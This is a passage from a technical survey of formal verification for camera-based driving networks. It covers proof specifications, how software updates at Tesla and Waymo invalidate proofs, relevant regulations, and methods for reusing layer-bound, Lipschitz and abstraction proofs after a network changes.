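The traffic-sign result may be less bad than it looks, because a timeout doesn't show that the network would fail. But in the digit results, the proof rate for yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues could prove robustness on only 16% of images under 10-centimetre movements and 1% under 1-degree rotations. Nobody had trained that network to be robust, so doing so might help.

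Using the smaller input limits the proof to new views of a stored photograph. The proof also assumes that the scene is mostly flat and that nothing comes out from behind anything else. These assumptions fit a stop sign reasonably well but fail when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The formula also holds for scenes with depth if the camera turns in place, but a camera on a moving car rarely does that.

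### Putting an image generator in front of the network

A more ambitious approach describes the whole scene with a few parameters. *CAMUS* proposes including a driving simulator in the property, because the simulator's settings determine where the pedestrians are. A verifier would then need a mathematical description of the simulator's rendering program, which *CAMUS* leaves to future work. A neural network that generates images is easier to handle, since the verifier can treat the generator and the perception network as one longer network.

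*Generate and Verify* (2020) takes this approach for a network that estimates the distance to a lane marker. If g generates an image from scene parameters s, the property can be that the network's estimate, f(g(s)), stays within a tolerance of the true distance, which the parameters determine. This largely solves the specification problem for generated images. The correct answer can vary across the region. A counterexample is a set of scene parameters from which an engineer can generate the corresponding image.

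In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) compress driving images into a few numbers, eight in one example, and put a decoder, which turns those numbers back into images, in front of the controller. The proof therefore covers the decoder's images, which differ from those a real camera produces. They assume that replacing a real image with its reconstruction changes the controller's output by at most ε, and aim to keep ε at about 1% of the output. If that bound held for every image, a proof could allow for the difference. With ε = 0.01, proving that the waypoint output stays between 0.36 and 0.64 on reconstructed images would also prove that it stays between 0.35 and 0.65 on real ones. However, engineers can measure ε only on the images they have, so the change in output for an unusual new image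 could exceed it.

The choice of generator also affects the bounds. Many generators take random numbers as extra inputs to represent variation that the scene parameters leave out. A verifier has to let all these inputs vary, which widens its bounds. The driving-scene generator in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) has ten random inputs, intended to capture things like lighting and road texture. It produces greyscale images of only 8 × 16 pixels to keep verification manageable.

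*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random inputs from the image generator. In one test, a simulated car brakes behind a stopped vehicle. The generator turns the distance and speed into a 96 × 96 greyscale image, a small network turns the image into a brake command, and the verifier tracks the car for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. Over ten small ranges of starting distance and speed, the bounds on the safety margin averaged 0.48 wide, compared with 1.83 for a generator with random inputs. Each range took about 0.65 seconds instead of 1.16.

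The drawback is that each combination of distance and speed now has only one image, so the proof does not cover the same situation in different light. The generator is also imperfect. On test images, replacing the real image with the generated one changed the brake command by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Geng and colleagues found that simulated trajectories differed from those with real images by 4.45% of the range of the state variables. Their proofs are sound for the system with the generator in place of the camera but do not bound the difference from the real system.

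Generators also create more work when the operational design domain grows. Parameshwaran and Wang trained separate generators for changes in brightness and for motion blur. Because the verifier analyses the generator and controller together, a new generator requires a new proof even if the controller hasn't changed.

### Starting at an inner layer

The input also shrinks if the proof skips the early layers and starts from the values they produce, as in Cheng and Yan's model-car experiment. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) used this approach earlier, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, on a network from Audi that computes the next waypoint and the direction of travel. They note that such networks can have millions of neurons. They attached a small learned component near the output layers to recognise properties of the image, such as "the road bends to the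 right", so that a specification could refer to them.

Verifying the network only from an inner layer onward leaves far fewer neurons to analyse and avoids handling pixels. But the proof then covers only a set of inner-layer values, and someone still has to show that the images the car encounters produce values inside that set. The learned component can also misclassify an image, in which case the proof may apply the wrong requirement.

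### When the output is a set of boxes or points

Camera networks also often have complicated outputs. A classifier only has to give the correct label the highest score, but the small object detector from the 2026 competition returns 21,125 numbers describing 845 candidate boxes. A pedestrian might count as detected if at least one box has the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap with the pedestrian. Many boxes could satisfy this, so the safe output set is a union of many pieces. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is not a linear function of the boxes' coordinates.

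Keypoint detectors, which locate particular points on an object, raise a different problem because checking each point separately can reject acceptable results. The goal is often to find the object's position and orientation, which depend on all the points together. Suppose a result is acceptable whenever two points' errors, e₁ and e₂, differ by at most 2 pixels. Separate checks would need a limit on each error, such as 1 pixel in either direction. They would then reject e₁ = e₂ = 3, although the difference is zero.

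*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) compares joint and separate checks on a network that finds 23 points on a parked aeroplane. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes colour images 64 pixels square. Each input region contained every blend of a photograph and one or more edited copies with people or vehicles pasted in. In the easiest setting, with one edited copy and the added object away from the aeroplane, the joint check proved 99.5% of cases in an average of 12 seconds, while separate checks proved 47.5% in 8 seconds. With half the permitted error in the aeroplane's pose, the joint check still proved 99%, but the separate checks proved none.

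The joint check became slower and less successful when the objects covered part of the aeroplane. With four edited images and the original error limit, it proved 52% of cases in an average of 231 seconds, although every case passed a test on 100 random blends. Some of the unproved cases may be due to loose bounds, and others may contain violations that the random tests missed. The regions are also narrow, since they include a half-transparent person in the chosen spot but not a solid person standing a metre to the left.

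### Is pixel-level robustness worth proving?

Critics argue that robustness to small pixel changes has little to do with safe driving. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists properties that matter more for autonomous systems, and many of them concern behaviour over time. For example, objects should not vanish from one moment to the next, and their motion should be physically plausible. A proof about one image cannot express that a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van is still there. Durand and colleagues add that a pixel neighbourhood large enough to include a change of viewpoint also includes many images that no camera movement could produce.

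*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends these certificates mainly as protection against attackers (ℓₚ refers to the usual measures of the size of a pixel change). A proof rules out every attack within the stated limit, whereas a defence that has only passed tests may fail against the next attack. The paper also argues that a network can be robust without losing accuracy, because under mild assumptions a function exists that is perfectly accurate, robust and efficient to certify. This does not guarantee that training will find such a function. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen make the more modest case that proof rates on the same test images help designers compare networks.

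These are good reasons to certify a network against attacks or to choose between two networks, but a pixel-level certificate is not evidence that a car will notice a pedestrian. For driving, the better argument for pixel-level verification is that the same software can prove more useful properties. Parameshwaran and Wang ran their proofs with α,β-CROWN, and Geng and colleagues used the bound-propagation library it is built on. Durand and colleagues adapted another existing verifier to accept their camera-motion bounds. Faster methods for pixel-level problems can therefore also speed up proofs about distance, speed or camera position, if someone has first described the images in those terms.

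## How often does development invalidate a proof?

A safety proof covers one input region D_in, one function f that the network computes, and one safe output set D_out. Ordinary development changes all three, often more than one at a time. Between April and August 2026, Tesla released new versions of its driving software one to four weeks apart.

### Which part of the property changes

| Change | Input region D_in | Network f | Safe output set D_out |
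|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions found in operation | Grows | Same | Same |
| New city or type of weather | Usually grows | Same, unless the developer retrains it | May need new limits, for example for narrower lanes |
| New camera | Different, because the same scene gives different pixels | Usually retrained | Different if it refers to positions in the image |
| Fine-tuning on collected failures | Usually grows to include the failures | New weights | Same |
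| Quantization or pruning for the vehicle's chip | Same | Altered weights, sometimes extra rounding steps | Same |
| New architecture | Same if the proof starts at the pixels | New layers | Same if the output format stays the same |

Where f stays the same, the old theorem still holds on its original region. Any change to f leaves the new network unproved.

Changing the camera can make a proof useless even if it remains true. In the waypoint example, the lane covered columns 78 to 145 of the image, so the safe interval ran from 0.35 to 0.65. The same lane might cover only columns 90 to 134 through a wider lens. A network could then stay within the old interval and still place the waypoint outside the lane.

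Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. Both reduce the computing resources a network needs, usually with little effect on its average accuracy. *Toward Continuous Verification of DNNs* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that after either change, or after fine-tuning, developers have to rerun a computationally intensive verifier from scratch. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the chip allows 256 evenly spaced values. Rounding then moves each weight by up to 0.0039. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum could shift by as much as 3.9. Most of the rounding errors will probably cancel, but the old proof does not bound the remaining error.

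Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, raises a similar problem. The robotaxi company Waymo trains "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle and distils them into smaller "student" models, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A proof would have to cover the student, because that is the network in the car. Tesla also distils its software to fit an older vehicle computer, as Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* reports. One release can therefore contain two networks that each need a proof.

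Restricting where a vehicle may drive shrinks D_in. Every remaining input was already in the old region, so an old proof would still hold with no further work. Waymo made such a restriction in April 2026, after one of its empty cars met a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down, and kept going. On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing by Waymo with the US road-safety agency. A proof about the perception network would not have prevented the incident, because the car had detected the water and the fault was in how it responded.

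### How a monitor enlarges the region

Some changes to D_in come from the car itself, as they do with the monitor in Cheng and Yan's model car. Suppose two neurons have recorded ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 3, and a new image produces the values 2.2 and 1. The first value is out of range, so the monitor widens the first neuron's range to 0 to 2.2.

The region grows by much more than the one new point. Δ_in now contains every pair whose first value is between 2 and 2.2 and whose second is between 0 and 3. The proof has to cover all these pairs, including combinations that images may never produce. With a thousand neurons, a single out-of-range reading adds a region that spans the full ranges of the other 999.

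Ordinary images can produce such readings. If the ranges come from 100,000 images and the new images are of the same general kind, the chance that the next image sets a new maximum for a given neuron is 1 in 100,001. Across 1,000 neurons, up to one image in a hundred would exceed some recorded maximum, and the next 100,000 images would set about 690 new maxima in total. A buffer around each range makes such readings rarer, but a wider buffer enlarges the region to prove, so the developer has to verify some of the enlargement in advance.

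This approach also depends on keeping the early layers unchanged. When Cheng and Yan fine-tuned their network, they fixed the weights of the convolutional layers so that every version would share the same input region. If those layers had changed, the same photograph would have produced different values at the point where the proof begins, and Cheng and Yan would have had to collect the recorded ranges again.

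### New cities, new weather and new vehicles

Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026, bringing it to 10 metropolitan areas (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026). By September it had reached 14 cities with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

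Tesla is expanding as well. RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) lists Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa among the cities where Tesla offers driverless rides.

These figures don't directly measure growth in D_in. Another suburb of Orlando may look much like the suburbs already covered, while a first winter with snow almost certainly produces new kinds of images.

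In Denver, Waymo began with only its new Ojai minivans, which carry the sixth generation of its driving system. It chose the city partly for its cold weather. Its preparations included mapping the roads and training the driving system, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. For a network that processes images from one of the minivan's cameras, D_in and f would probably have changed at the same time, and so would D_out if it referred to positions in the image.

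### Releases that changed perception

Tesla has disclosed at least three upgrades to the vision encoder in FSD (Supervised) since it released version 14 in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 release notes* (2025) documents that release. FSD (Supervised) is driver-assistance software that still requires the driver to watch the road, and its vision encoder turns camera images into numbers that the rest of the network uses.

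The first came with v14.2, which gave the encoder higher-resolution features, according to globalchinaev's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.2.1 with major neural network vision encoder upgrade*. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reports that the second came with v14.3 in April 2026. Tesla also rewrote the compiler and runtime, the software that translates the network for the car's computer and runs it there. This rewrite alone need not change any weights, but it can change how the computer rounds numbers, which could invalidate a proof that holds only narrowly.

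Tesla began rolling out the third upgrade, v15, on 21 November 2026 and described it as an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list an encoder trained on millions of internet videos, along with better detection of road signs, small animals and debris.

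Waymo updated its cars' perception after they had driven into motorway construction zones. On one day in April 2026, five cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs without recognising them. Waymo restricted motorway driving on 19 May and began updating its cars on 16 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave these zones more priority over other hazards. The filing does not identify the networks involved, so the improvement may have come partly from other software.

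### Releases where the change is not disclosed

Most releases are harder to classify. After v14.3, Tesla issued a series of smaller versions. Tessie, a site that copies Tesla's release notes, covers the first in *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026).

| Version | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous row | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| v14.3 | 7 April | – | Tesla North |
| v14.3.1 | 14 April | 7 | Tessie |
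| v14.3.2 | 23 April | 9 | Tessie |
| v14.3.3 | 17 May | 24 | Tessie |
| v14.3.4 | 15 June | 29 | Tessie |
| v14.3.5 | 13 July | 28 | Tessie |
| v14.3.7 | 1 August | 19 | Tessie |

The average gap is 19 days. According to Tessie, Tesla also released a version of v14.3.5 labelled "Down Under" on 28 July. Tesla had reached v14.3.13 by mid-November.

The notes for all the smaller versions in the table contain the same sentence about an upgraded vision encoder. Outsiders can't tell whether Tesla retrained the encoder each time or copied the sentence from the v14.3 notes. Which weights changed makes little difference to a proof about the whole end-to-end network, but a proof about the encoder alone would still hold after a release that left the encoder unchanged.

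The software release behind Waymo's school-bus recall, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were blocking it. The feature that made them move out of the way was older, but this behaviour appeared only with the new release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

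The filing describes no change to perception. But Waymo's foundation model lets training signals pass through all its components, so work on prediction could also alter the perception weights. Waymo has not disclosed whether that happened here. Either way, the recall is a good reason to check a system again after an update, because a change in one component caused a failure through another that had worked before.

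An earlier recall, for collisions with gates and chains, is just as ambiguous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how the system detected the object or how it responded. Waymo's remedy was a release dated 7 November 2024 that reached the whole fleet by 26 December.

### What the rules require after a change

The main rules and standards require evidence that the system is safe enough. The available accounts of them do not list formal proof of a neural network among the requirements, so a developer whose proof is invalidated does not breach a duty to prove its networks safe.

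UN Regulation 185 on automated driving systems, one of the global rules that the United Nations forum approved in June 2026, requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A co-chair of the drafting group said the regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A formal proof could be part of that evidence.

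UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained AI system as a new version, which needs validation, verification and assessment again before a controlled update under Regulation 156. "Verification" here means checking a system against its requirements, which testing can do. More specific rules on retraining may follow. Japan has been collecting views on end-to-end driving systems, including how to handle retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments and industry broadly agree that Regulation 185 already applies to such systems, but Japan's next step could include amendments.

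The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, Regulation 2022/1426 provides for a safety management system, criteria for judging the manufacturer's validation results (including those from simulation), and reporting of data from vehicles in use. A 2026 amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on the number of vehicles that can receive approval, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

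*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) explains that the EU rules and the earlier UN Regulation 157 both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. A regulator may therefore accept a small remaining risk, whereas a single counterexample defeats a formal proof, however unlikely the input. Regulators also care about the risk outside D_in, which a proof does not cover.

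Industry standards also rely on risk criteria and evidence. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard requires criteria for acceptable risk. After an update, the developer has to judge the new version against those criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, both require the developer to keep a safety argument valid as the system changes. UL 4600 also recommends monitoring for abnormal cases in operation, and Cheng and Yan take this to mean that developers should then improve the network. Following that advice leads to the enlargements and weight changes that invalidate a proof.

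In 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN's draft global technical regulation, partly to inform possible US rules (NHTSA, 2026). For now, a developer can fix a problem first and recall the software afterwards. In the school-bus case, Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and decided on the recall on 2 December.

Waymo, for example, applies twelve acceptance criteria in place of proof before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or adopts new vehicle platforms, according to *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers produce part of the evidence by running each candidate release through simulated scenarios, some carried over from earlier releases and others created for new operating conditions. The old scenarios remain useful after the weights change because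 rerunning them takes no new analysis.

### Fitting a proof into a release cycle

To illustrate what adding a formal proof to every release would require, suppose that a full proof takes eleven days on one set of machines and that the developer releases new software every two weeks. Both figures are assumptions, and a proof may not be possible at all for a full-size production network.

If the proof starts only when the network is final, it takes 11 of the 14 days, or 79% of the cycle. Training, simulation and everything else must fit into the remaining three days. If the verifier finds a counterexample on the last day of the proof, the developer must retrain the network and start another 11-day proof, which ends at least 22 days after the first began.

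The developer could train the next version while the verifier checks the current one. One set of machines could then keep up with the releases, but every release would be at least eleven days old when it reached the road. Supporting a second, distilled network for older cars would double the work to 22 machine-days per cycle, more than one set of machines can do.

Real schedules are less regular than this. Two of the gaps between Tesla's versions, 7 and 9 days, were too short for an eleven-day proof, while the others left 8 to 18 days to spare. Waymo's staged rollouts would allow more time. The August 2025 release took until mid-September to reach most of the fleet, so a proof could have finished during the rollout, although some cars would have been driving on an unproved network. Urgent fixes leave less time. In the school-bus case, Waymo decided on the update on 30 October and began installing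 it six days later.

Nightly training requires much more machine time. If each night produces a new candidate network and the developer wants a proof for each one, every two-week cycle adds 14 × 11 = 154 machine-days of work, while one set of machines supplies 14. That set could prove about one candidate in eleven, and the backlog would grow by ten machine-days every day. Eleven sets could keep up, but each result would still take eleven days, and by then the engineers would have moved on to newer candidates. Splitting each proof across all eleven sets could cut the delay to a day, but only if the work divided perfectly.

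A developer can avoid most of this by proving only the candidates chosen for release. Proving every nightly candidate on one set of machines would require proofs to average a day or less, so reusing earlier proofs would have to save at least 91% of the work.

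## Which parts of a layer-by-layer proof can be used again?

A proof built from layer bounds is a chain of smaller proofs, and a change to the region or the network often breaks only some of the links. Layer bounds are sets S₁, …, Sₙ that contain every value each layer can take on the input region. Cheng and Yan require them to meet three conditions:

- Layer 1 sends every input in D_in into S₁.
- Layer i + 1 sends every point of Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, for each i from 1 to n − 1.
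- Sₙ lies inside the safe output set D_out.

Reuse depends on the middle condition, which holds for every point of Sᵢ, including points that no image in D_in produces. So if D_in grows, every link after the first layer still holds. If only the weights of layer 4 change, only the link from S₃ to S₄ is in doubt.

Bounds can be correct without forming such a chain. In the earlier example, each layer replaced (u, v) with (u + v, u − v), and linear bound propagation found the exact half-width of 2 after two layers. But the box of half-width 2 around the first layer's values contains the point (2, 2), which the second layer sends to (4, 0), outside the second box. Both boxes are correct for the original inputs, but the second doesn't follow from the first. An engineer who wants to reuse a proof therefore has to store bounds that the verifier proved for every point in the preceding set, and these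 are often wider.

Cheng and Yan give several conditions under which the old bounds, or another stored part of the proof, are enough to solve the new verification problem. Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, so if one fails, the changed network may still be safe, but its safety has to be proved another way.

### When the region grows

Their first condition applies when the network stays the same and the region grows from D_in to D_in ∪ Δ_in. If

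g₂(g₁(x)) is in S₂ for every x in D_in ∪ Δ_in,

then the network is safe on the whole enlarged region.

Take any x in the enlarged region and let x₂ = g₂(g₁(x)), which is in S₂ by assumption. The old proof showed that layer 3 sends every point of S₂ into S₃, so g₃(x₂) is in S₃. The same argument for layers 4 to n shows that f(x) is in Sₙ, which lies inside D_out. The verifier therefore only has to analyse the first two layers, however many come after them.

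Cheng and Yan illustrate the condition with the start of a small network. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, originally lie between −1 and 1, and its first four neurons compute

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)
n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

Suppose the upper limit of both inputs rises from 1 to b. Interval propagation gives n₁ and n₂ an upper bound of b + 2 each and n₃ a lower bound of 0, so the upper bound for n₄ is 2(b + 2) + 2(b + 2) = 8 + 4b. At b = 1 this is 12, the bound stored in the old proof.

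The true maximum is much lower, because n₁ and n₂ cannot both be large:

- If both are active, then n₁ + n₂ = −(x₁ + x₂), which is at most 2, so n₄ is at most 4.
- If only n₁ is active, then n₄ is at most 2(x₁ − 2x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ − 3x₂, which is at most b + 3.
- If only n₂ is active, then n₄ is at most 2(−2x₁ + x₂), which is at most 4 + 2b. The input (−1, b) reaches this value.

For any b of at least 1, the maximum is therefore 4 + 2b.

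| Upper input limit b | Interval bound on n₄ | True maximum of n₄ | Does the true maximum fit under 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 12.4 | 6.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | Yes, exactly |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | No |

At b = 1.1, interval propagation gives 12.4 and the reuse attempt fails. An exact check gives 6.2 and succeeds. Cheng and Yan do this check with mixed-integer programming, which represents the two cases of each ReLU with a variable that is 0 or 1. This check would be far too slow for a large network but is easy for four neurons.

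The condition applies to layer 2 because the stored bounds at layer 1 usually have no slack. On a box of inputs, interval propagation already finds the exact range of each first-layer neuron. When b rises to 1.1, n₁ can reach 3.1, which is outside its old range of 0 to 3, so a better verifier would not help. By the second layer the stored bounds are loose, and a more precise method can use the slack to show that the updated network stays within them.

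An old proof with loose bounds is therefore easier to reuse than one with tight bounds, as long as the loose bounds were good enough to prove safety. If the old verifier had computed the exact bound of 6 for n₄, the new maximum of 6.2 would have exceeded it. Reuse depends on the slack, which is the room between what the old proof established and the limit of what is safe. In this example, some of that slack is in the middle of the network.

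A verifier can also save work by checking only the added inputs, since the old proof still covers the rest. In the small network, the added inputs form two thin boxes. In one, x₁ lies between 1 and 1.1, and n₂ is always inactive. In the other, x₂ lies between 1 and 1.1 while x₁ is at most 1, and n₁ is always inactive. Ordinary interval propagation bounds n₄ by 6.2 in both boxes, so this enlargement needs no exact method. A network with more inputs can have one such box for every limit that moves.

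If the new values don't fit inside S₂, they may still fit inside the old set at a later layer. The verifier computes new bounds S′₁, S′₂ and so on for the enlarged region, and at each step checks whether the next layer maps the new set into that layer's old set. As soon as it does, the rest of the old proof applies. ReLUs make this more likely. Suppose a neuron's value before its ReLU used to lie between −3 and −0.4 and now lies between −3.2 and −0.1. The neuron outputs 0 in both cases, so that part of the enlargement has no effect on later layers.

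Checking whether old bounds cover the new ones takes time, so reuse can slow verification by 1% to 14% when they rarely do, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026).

Some other stored facts become false when the region grows, as Cheng and Yan note for cutting planes. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the inequality δ₂ ≤ δ₁ meant that the second neuron is never active while the first is inactive, which was true while x₂ was at most 1. If the limit rises to 1.2, the input (2, 1.15) gives z₁ = −0.05 and z₂ = 1.85, so the second neuron is active while the first is inactive. A solver that kept the inequality could miss a counterexample.

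### Letting a Lipschitz constant absorb the enlargement

Another condition avoids analysing the layers again. A Lipschitz constant of f is a number ℓ such that

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ℓ |x₁ − x₂|

for all inputs x₁ and x₂. It limits how quickly the output can change. Let κ be a distance such that every added input lies within κ of some input in D_in. The output for an added input then lies within ℓκ of an output that the old proof covered. If Sₙ still fits inside D_out after growing by ℓκ in every direction, the network is safe on the enlarged region.

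In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs that used to lie between 1 and 2 can now lie between 0.99 and 2.01. The corners of the new region are farthest from the old one, at a distance of √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.0141, which they round up to κ = 0.02. With ℓ = 100, the output can move by at most ℓκ = 2. The old output bounds of [1, 8] therefore widen to [−1, 10], which fits inside the safe set [−10, 10].

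The enlarged range only just fits, with no slack left at the upper end and 9 units left at the lower end. Without the rounding, the upper bound would have been about 9.41. Any κ above 0.02 would make the condition fail, even if the network's real outputs never left [1, 8].

κ depends heavily on how many inputs change. If every one of d inputs gains a margin of ε, the corners of the new region lie ε√d from the old one. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so one extra brightness step per pixel gives κ ≈ 1.5. Suppose the safe interval for the waypoint output is 0.35 to 0.65 and the old proof put the output between 0.37 and 0.63. The slack is 0.02, so the condition requires ℓ to be at most 0.013. The condition is much better suited to the kind of enlargement that a monitor produces. If one neuron's range grows from [0, 2] to [0, 2.2], κ is 0.2 however many other neurons there are.

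The main difficulty is finding a good value of ℓ. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers. According to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026), the exact problem is intractable even for the simplest input-convex networks, whose output is restricted to be a convex function of the input. Reuse is sound with any upper bound on the constant, but a loose bound uses up more of the slack than necessary.

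The simplest upper bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed it for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and got about 10²⁷ before training. With that constant and the waypoint network's slack of 0.02, a network could tolerate an enlargement of only 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Over training, the gap between this upper bound and the steepest slope they observed on real images reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Vision transformers have no global bound of this kind because of the products in their attention layers.

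Khromov and Singh think the observed slopes are much closer to ℓ than the upper bound is. For a small classifier with two inputs, the steepest slope at the training points was 136, dense sampling of the whole region found 144, and the upper bound was 389. But a slope measured on samples is only a lower bound on ℓ, and a proof needs an upper bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of estimation methods, describes the same trade-off between statistical estimates, which scale well but certify nothing, and the tighter certified methods, which need much more computation.

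A constant that holds only near the region is more promising. The argument above compares an added input with a nearby old one, so ℓ only needs to hold on a ball that contains the enlarged region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes certified constants for such balls in time that grows only linearly with depth. An engineer could choose a ball somewhat larger than the current region and reuse its constant for later enlargements that stay inside it.

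The paper's tests used randomly generated networks with up to 70 layers of 120 neurons. For a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the paper's bound was more than 10⁷ times tighter than that of an established global method, which had to process the network in pieces. The gains were largest where the network's output changed little across the ball. These networks had only five inputs, so the results provide little evidence about networks that process camera images. The bound applies to one set of weights, so it must be computed again after fine-tuning.

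### When the weights change

After fine-tuning, each layer gᵢ becomes a slightly different layer g′ᵢ, and every link that involves a changed layer has to be proved again. Cheng and Yan's condition is that the new layers respect the old bounds:

- g′₁ sends every input in D_in ∪ Δ_in into S₁.
- g′ᵢ₊₁ sends every point of Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, for each i from 1 to n − 2.
- g′ₙ sends every point of Sₙ₋₁ into D_out.

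If all n checks succeed, they form a complete new chain, and the fine-tuned network is safe. The last check only requires the outputs to fall within D_out, not the old Sₙ, so it can use all the slack at the output.

The checks are independent, so n machines can run them at the same time. Each check is also far smaller than the full problem. A ten-layer network with 50 unstable neurons per layer has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but a single layer has at most 2⁵⁰. If the stored bounds are boxes, the verifier needs no case splitting, because interval propagation through one layer gives the exact range of each neuron.

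The drawback is that each layer's outputs must stay within that layer's old bounds after the update. As with rounding, small changes to many weights can add up, so a neuron's old upper bound needs room for their total effect. Bounds taken directly from interval propagation leave no room, so even a tiny increase in a neuron's maximum invalidates that layer's step of the proof. An engineer can create room by storing slightly wider bounds from the start, provided that the final layer's bounds still lie inside D_out.

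Checking several layers as one block can succeed where a single-layer check fails. In the small network, suppose fine-tuning changes n₁ to ReLU(1.1x₁ − 2x₂) while the inputs stay between −1 and 1. The maximum of n₁ rises to 3.1, so the single-layer check fails. But the true maximum of n₄ is still 6, because it occurs where n₁ is 0. A check of both layers together therefore passes easily, and it doesn't use the old bounds on n₁.

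Cheng and Yan generalise this to any choice of stored layers. For a network with six layers, the engineer might keep only S₂ and S₄, which leaves three independent problems:

1. Do layers 1 and 2 send the whole input region into S₂?
2. Do layers 3 and 4 send S₂ into S₄?
3. Do layers 5 and 6 send S₄ into D_out?

Longer blocks give the verifier more chances to find that extreme values cannot occur together, but each block contains more neurons to analyse. With a single block of six layers, the engineer has to re-verify the whole network.

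### Covering the new network with the old simplified one

In network abstraction, the verifier analyses a smaller network f̂, whose outputs cover those of the original network f, instead of analysing f directly. Cheng and Yan observe that if f̂ also covers the fine-tuned network f′ on D_in, the old proof about f̂ applies to f′ without another run of the verifier.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build such a network by merging neurons. They consider properties of the form "the output never exceeds c", so the smaller network's output must never be lower than the original's. Before merging, they split each neuron into up to four copies, so that raising a copy's value always moves the final output in the same direction and all its outgoing weights have the same sign. For copies that raise the output, the merged neuron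 takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights. For copies that lower it, the merged neuron takes the smaller of each pair of incoming weights and still sums the outgoing weights.

One of their examples contains the expression

8 ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4 ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are never negative. The larger incoming weights are 4 and −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 12, so the merged version is 12 ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). It is never smaller than the original.

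The example also suggests which weight changes such a network can absorb. If fine-tuning turns the 2 into 2.3 and the −3 into −2.8, the larger weights are still 4 and −1, so merging produces the same small network and the old proof still holds. If fine-tuning instead raises the outgoing weight from 4 to 4.1, merging gives 12.1 in place of 12. The old small network still covers the new one in this case, but someone has to show that separately. For a two-sided limit such as the waypoint interval, the engineer also needs a second small network that bounds the output from below.

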